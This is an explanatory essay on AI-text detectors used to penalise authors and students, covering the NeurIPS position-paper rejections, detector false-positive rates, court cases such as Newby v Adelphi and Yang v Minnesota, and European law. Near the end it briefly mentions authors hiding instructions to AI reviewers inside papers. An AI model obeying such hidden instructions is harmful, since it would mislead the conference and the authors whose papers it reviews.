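The chairs cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. The evidence is strong for human writing without AI help. Masrour and colleagues report rates of 0.02% on 62,971 academic texts and 0.01% on 65,053 biomedical papers. An outside test of the same version came after the rejections, in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts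 that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, a rate of 0.02% (95% interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). At that rate, an auditor should expect about 0.2 false flags in 969 papers.

These tests compare AI text with unaided human text, so they don't measure the false positive rate for authors who used AI within the rules. The closest test on the model card used academic writing that had gone through Google Translate, and the detector flagged one of 600 texts (0.17%). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that counting "mixed" labels as AI use also raises the false positive rate, for both Pangram and GPTZero, but NeurIPS counted only windows in the top category.

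A rule-breaker's chance of being caught can also depend on which model they used. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions reduce abstracts to key points and then expand those points back into abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that came out after the NeurIPS decisions.

### Words or ideas

The chairs say they regulate the prose itself because AI text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. They accept that a careful author might verify every line and use AI only to rephrase human ideas. But a reader can't tell that author from a careless one, and the chairs think authors who use AI heavily should have to show that they were careful.

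How often such careful authors get flagged depends on how common they are. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, works through an example. Suppose 40% of authors do their own thinking and much of the writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so about

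40 / (40 + 20) = 2/3

of flagged papers come from authors who left much of the thinking to AI. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, rejection is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 2/3, so this case is exactly on the line. If the careful group is 25% and the first group shrinks to 35%, the probability falls to 62% and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection. The post treats these percentages as guesses.

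In this model, a better detector barely helps, because it can't separate the two groups that used AI for the prose. But both groups broke the NeurIPS rule, so flagging either is correct, and the objection is to the rule rather than to Pangram's accuracy.

The appeals procedure came closer to a rule about ideas. For each of the 123 papers, authors had until June 15 to supply a version history that included a checkpoint from before the AI edits, one from just after, and the final paper. They had to show that AI had added no new substantive content and that people had checked the result. An author who wrote a full draft and had AI reword all of it could perhaps pass that test, even though the policy allowed only copy-editing. For the 178 rejected papers, authors had no ordinary way to make the same case.

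### The charge that the detector was uncalibrated

The complaint that Pangram was not calibrated for this purpose began with a post on Reddit's machine-learning forum, "NeurIPS used uncalibrated AI detector for desk rejections". The track had just rejected a paper by the post's author, Asleep-Requirement13. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, an AI-generated summary of the post, the author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The author adds that such scores don't necessarily mean AI wrote the papers.

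The summary gives no dates for the chairs' papers. Scores that high would be serious evidence of false positives if the papers were written before ChatGPT, but they might reflect real AI editing if the papers are recent. All the scores are below the 80% needed for most of the penalties, but a paper at 69% could have fallen under the rule for authors who declared no AI use, if the score held with 100-word windows.

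The Czech tests showed that the general point is sound. The chairs chose their cut-offs by judgment rather than deriving them from a target error rate, but their control set of 159 human papers was large enough for a useful guarantee. The smallest possible conformal p-value is then 1/160. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag every submission that outscored all 159 papers, as long as at least 122 submissions did so. With default windows, more than 600 did.

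That guarantee would require unaided position papers from 2026 to be exchangeable with FAccT papers from 2022, and it would cover only authors who used no AI. To cover permitted copy-editing, the chairs could have used AI to copy-edit all 159 papers and ranked the submissions against the edited versions, as *Watermark in the Classroom* did with student essays. This would have tested the rule authors had to follow, on whole papers and with far more than ten examples.

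NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers had authors who sent evidence, or how many of those appeals succeeded. Successful appeals would give some idea of how often careful authors get high scores, though only among papers that scored between 80% and 90%. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so authors who want to contest a score may no longer be able to reproduce it. The Decoder reports that, according to the company, the successor version, Pangram 4, can distinguish lightly polished text from fully generated text.

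## What courts and institutions require before a penalty

NeurIPS could reject 178 position papers without offering an ordinary appeal because it is a private organisation that sets its own rules. A public university in the United States has less freedom because it is part of the government, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts generally accept, or assume for the sake of argument, that this protects a student's place at a public university.

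### Notice, a hearing and the risk of error

The Supreme Court set the minimum in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), after public schools in Ohio had suspended students for up to ten days without a hearing. The Court held that a school must tell the student the charge. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and hear the student's side. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require more. If a student denies using AI, the school should therefore at least tell the student that its evidence is a detector score and let the student respond.

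Courts decide how much more process a student is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh what the student stands to lose, the risk of a wrong result (and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

A detector's false-positive rate affects the risk of a wrong result but does not equal it. Suppose a university scans 10,000 essays with the test from the earlier examples, which has 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate, and meets every flagged student before deciding. Suppose these meetings clear 80% of the flagged students who were honest and mistakenly clear 10% of those who used AI.

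| | AI share 10% | AI share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged students | 990 | 189 |
| Honest students penalised without meetings | 90 | 99 |
| Honest students penalised after meetings | 18 | 20 |
| Share of penalties that are wrong, without meetings | 9% | 52% |
| Share of penalties that are wrong, after meetings | 2% | 20% |
| Meetings for each wrongful penalty avoided | 14 | 2.4 |

A university with widespread cheating can argue that it must hold many hearings to prevent each mistake, but one with little cheating has hardly any excuse for skipping them. Both calculations assume that the 1% false positive rate holds for these students. If the true rate is 4.5% and the AI share is 10%, 81 honest students still face a penalty after the meetings, almost as many as the university expected to penalize wrongly by relying on the detector alone.

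In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, and the Supreme Court concluded that statistics alone rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. It also held that procedures should be designed for typical cases rather than rare exceptions. That favours judging a detector by its average false-positive rate, which does little to help a student whose unaided writing triggers it far more often than average.

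### Newby v. Adelphi University

The Fourteenth Amendment doesn't bind private universities, so their students must rely on state law. In New York, a court can annul a private university's disciplinary decision only if the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) applied this standard to a finding that began with a detector score.

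Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The detector Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%, which means it attributed all the text it assessed to AI, not that AI use was certain. According to Newsday, Oelze also wrote that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. Oelze reported that Newby admitted when they met that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

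Newby denied the charge in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both detectors gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. On December 3, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notified him that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again. He encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed on December 5, complaining that he had not received a fair hearing or an adviser. LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough. The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's mother told Newsday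 that the family spent six figures on legal costs.

On January 28, 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She called the finding and the rejection of Newby's appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" because she thought Oelze's email at least undermined the accusation. She also listed three faults in the procedure. Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser, although it had promised this in its code of conduct. LaCombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors. He had also ruled on an appeal against his own decision, which left the promised right of appeal largely meaningless.

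Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate, though Adelphi had defended it in court as reliable, and she cited no false-positive rate. She also did not find that Newby wrote the essay without AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that she did. She might well have let the 100% score stand if Oelze had maintained his accusation and another official had weighed the two contrary results before rejecting the appeal. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because New York's Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name.

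The decision's closest thing to a rule about detectors is that a university must consider contrary results from other detectors. The weight of those results depends on how many detectors someone tried. If every detector independently misses 10% of AI texts, a student who used AI and tried ten detectors has a 26% chance of getting at least two clean results. Nothing in the decision suggests that Newby's family did this, but a panel should ask how many detectors the student's side tried. It should ask the accuser the same question, because trying many detectors also makes a false flag more likely.

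### Yang, and the suits still open

Unlike Adelphi, which lost a case over a workshop, the University of Minnesota won a case over an expulsion. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an exam in August 2024 that banned AI tools. Four faculty graders suspected that he had used one because they thought his answers didn't match his earlier writing and covered ideas from outside the course. They also found near-identical examples and phrasing when they put the questions to ChatGPT. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, Yang submitted a 35-page defence and had a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and he could question witnesses. The five-member panel unanimously found against him, and a vice provost rejected his appeal. Because of the expulsion, he also lost the right to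 stay in the United States.

A federal judge dismissed Yang's constitutional claims in October 2025, finding that detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal satisfied due process. LCW describes the dismissal as without prejudice, which would let Yang sue again. *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed with prejudice the claim that the expulsion itself was irrational, which would prevent him from bringing that claim again. Both accounts can be right if he can refile only his complaint about the procedure, since the judge also considered that complaint premature.

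The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion from the University of Minnesota on February 2, 2026. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, notes that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work, and to inconsistencies in his testimony. Yang objected that the university had sent him a link to some of the AI evidence only towards the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. Some of his other lawsuits were still open at the time.

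The two cases suggest that judges look mainly at the procedure and leave the university to weigh the evidence. Their deference doesn't make the evidence in Yang's case more accurate than a detector score. The graders' false-positive rate is unknown, and an honest answer to a standard exam question may resemble ChatGPT's because both are conventional. Convention would be a much weaker explanation for exact matches over long passages.

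A suit against the University of Michigan may test a different argument. The university put a student on probation for using AI in course papers and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued on February 9, 2026, under disability law as well as due process, arguing that traits of her writing that come from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder could look like AI. Disability law may give more weight to how a procedure affects people like her, while courts applying *Mathews* consider the generality of cases. The latest ruling, which Reason covered, came on July 28 and decided only that she can't sue under a pseudonym. Students who challenge a finding in court may therefore have to be publicly named alongside the accusation.

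A business student accused of using AI on an exam is suing Yale, a private university, which gave him an F and suspended him for a year. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025) describes the suit as possibly the first of its kind. The student asked the judge to reinstate him in time to graduate with his class. According to Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, the judge refused because the student had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and so did not have to decide who was right about the exam.

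Internal appeals are far cheaper than lawsuits, and some succeed. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F this way.

### Who has to prove what

American university hearings usually require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, as Adelphi's code did. The standard is much higher in the Netherlands, where the Council of State, the highest court for education disputes, held in three rulings in summer 2026 that an examination board must establish AI fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The University of Groningen's own appeals board applies the same standard.

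The difference is large when the only evidence is a flag. The table shows how common AI use must be among the students for a flag alone to reach each level of certainty, using a test with 90% power. (Courts don't attach a percentage to reasonable doubt, so the last two rows are only illustrations.)

| Probability that the student used AI | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
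| Over 50% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 17% | 49% |
| 99% | 52% | 83% |

In a class where 2% of students used AI, a flag from the better test makes AI use more likely than not, which meets the preponderance standard. But 35% of the flagged students would be innocent. The standard therefore gives honest students little protection from a detector's errors, even when the university applies it correctly and knows the error rate.

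Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes the Dutch cases, which concerned faulty references. A marketing student at Groningen admitted that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise his bibliography, which introduced errors. An earlier version without the errors supported his account. The university still found fraud, because the thesis cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography and looked invented. The judge searched online and quickly found a plausible match for each. He cleared the student and ruled that some AI errors are only mistakes, which call for a lower mark rather than a punishment.

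A student in Rotterdam lost her case because she had AI compile whole bibliographies without properly declaring it, which her programme required. A student in Maastricht, who denied using AI, also lost. She blamed her errors on a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, but the judge could not find the errors in the notes she submitted. He acknowledged that there was no conclusive proof but decided that fraud was the best explanation. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt, unless every other explanation was very weak. In practice, the university must prove its case, but a student whose work contains invented references needs a believable account of how they got there.

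In England and Wales, students who have used up their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman. It reviews whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, but does not decide for itself whether the student used AI. It can recommend a new hearing or compensation. A decision in the student's favour therefore means, much like Marber's, that the university handled the case badly. The Office's guidance puts the burden of proof on the university, normally on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

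### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A failed course or an expulsion would probably qualify. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

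Having a lecturer make the final decision may not exempt a university from the EU's rules on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. By analogy, a detector score could count as the decision if a misconduct panel nearly always follows it. The analogy is untested, and it fails if panels regularly clear students with high scores. Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR with looser rules, but people still have a right to contest significant automated decisions and to have a human intervene.

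The EU AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests". That wording arguably covers a detector that checks essays from a timed exam. It less clearly covers one that checks coursework weeks later, though such a detector might count as a system for evaluating learning outcomes, which the Act also classes as high-risk. A conference's detector for papers or reviews appears to fall outside the education category.

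A high-risk classification would matter to students because the system's provider would have to state its accuracy, including for particular groups of people where appropriate, and its users would have to assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

### The cost of not acting

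Universities and conferences have good reasons to act without perfect evidence. If a university stops enforcing its rules, students who do their own work compete for grades with students who don't. Jim Samuel, a researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be certain enough that someone used AI, but that letting students get top grades with it unchecked would be very counterproductive. An Ivy League economics professor complained that his university would have ignored AI cheating on a midterm if he had not gone public, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026).

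Research by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, drawing on 244 staff and 91 students, found that AI can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort from the student (cited in Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*). AI misuse can also harm authors in peer review, who can lose a publication because a reviewer pasted in a chatbot's false claims.

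These harms justify investigating flags and count toward the government's interest in the *Mathews* balance, but they don't make a flag more accurate. Institutions can also reduce the need for flags by holding supervised or oral exams, or by grading drafts, as Goldbach recommends. All of this takes staff time, which is scarce where adjunct lecturers earn roughly $2,000 per class.

### Safeguards in use

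After complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, the ICLR 2026 conference announced that it would use detectors only to choose which ones should be checked by area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews. Because detectors can produce false positives, the conference would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

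This removes most of the false accusations. In a collection of 10,000 papers, 10% of them AI-written, the detector wrongly flags 90 authors. If one human-written paper in 20 contains a reference that looks invented, only four or five of those 90 would face a penalty. Enforcement would be uneven, though, since about 450 other human-written papers would have the same fault but go unpenalized because nobody checked them. ICLR can answer that invented references break its rules whoever produced them. But, as the Groningen case showed, a reference can look invented and still be real, so the area chair has to search for it properly.

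Human review is less useful when the reviewer just endorses the score. At Adelphi, a group of faculty reviewed the report, but LaCombe never considered the contrary evidence. It would be better for someone to assess the essay, the sources and the student's explanation before seeing the score.

An interview can provide evidence that doesn't depend on writing style. In a case at Maastricht University, the examination board argued that a student could not answer questions about the content of her work or explain its key concepts. That is a good reason for suspicion if the interview comes soon after the deadline, but after a long delay, which this student complained of, an honest author may also have forgotten details. The board also relied on a tutor's judgment that her written language was far better than her spoken language. This is weaker evidence, because many people write a second language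 much better than they speak it, and detectors may wrongly flag these same people.

Drafts helped the Groningen student and notes hurt the one from Maastricht, so records can count for or against a student. Since someone who used AI could also fake a version history, drafts are most useful when they contain something hard to invent afterwards, such as a tutor's comments. A university that wants to rely on drafts should tell students, before they start writing, to keep them. Otherwise it penalises students for not saving files that nobody had asked for, and in effect moves the burden of proof onto them. NeurIPS openly shifted that burden when it required version histories for 123 papers.

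*AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the detector's reliability at the hearing. To do that, students need the university to disclose the detector's name and version, the threshold, the score, and the false-positive rate on comparable human writing. The number of documents scanned also matters, because a scan of thousands of essays will produce some false flags. A flag is much stronger evidence if a lecturer scanned a single essay because its references didn't exist.

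An appeal can catch mistakes only if it is heard by someone who was not involved in the original decision. Adelphi did not provide such a review, but Minnesota sent Yang's appeal to a vice provost who had not sat on the panel. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) also recommends a new reviewer for appeals at private schools in California, where the law requires notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond even though the constitutional rules don't apply.

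### Penalties for co-authors

A penalty on a paper also falls on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* explicitly allows this. If an author hides instructions to AI reviewers in a paper, the conference may reject all of that author's submissions, whether or not the co-authors knew. It may do the same if an author breaks its policy on AI use in reviewing, and it rejected papers on that basis after its 2026 audit.

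Shared responsibility is easier to defend for the paper's contents. The submitting author must make sure that all co-authors have seen and approved the final version, so each can object to AI-written text or at least ask about it. The same reasoning supports rejecting a paper with invented references even if only one author added them.

Co-authors have no legitimate way to check how a colleague reviewed someone else's paper, because ICML requires reviewers to keep everything about the manuscripts they assess confidential. The threat of losing a paper and letting down colleagues may still deter the reviewer. But co-authors can protect themselves only by choosing their collaborators carefully, and a student whose supervisor is on the paper may have little choice.

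Rejecting a paper is different from finding each of its authors guilty of misconduct, and they can submit it elsewhere. A conference can preserve that difference by recording the violation only against the person who committed it. ICML's rules allow this, since the conference collects the names of individuals found to have violated its standards. It may share those names with other conferences and journals that ask for them, so a mistaken finding could damage a reviewer's standing at those venues too. The rules provide for an investigation by the programme chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee but set out no right of appeal.
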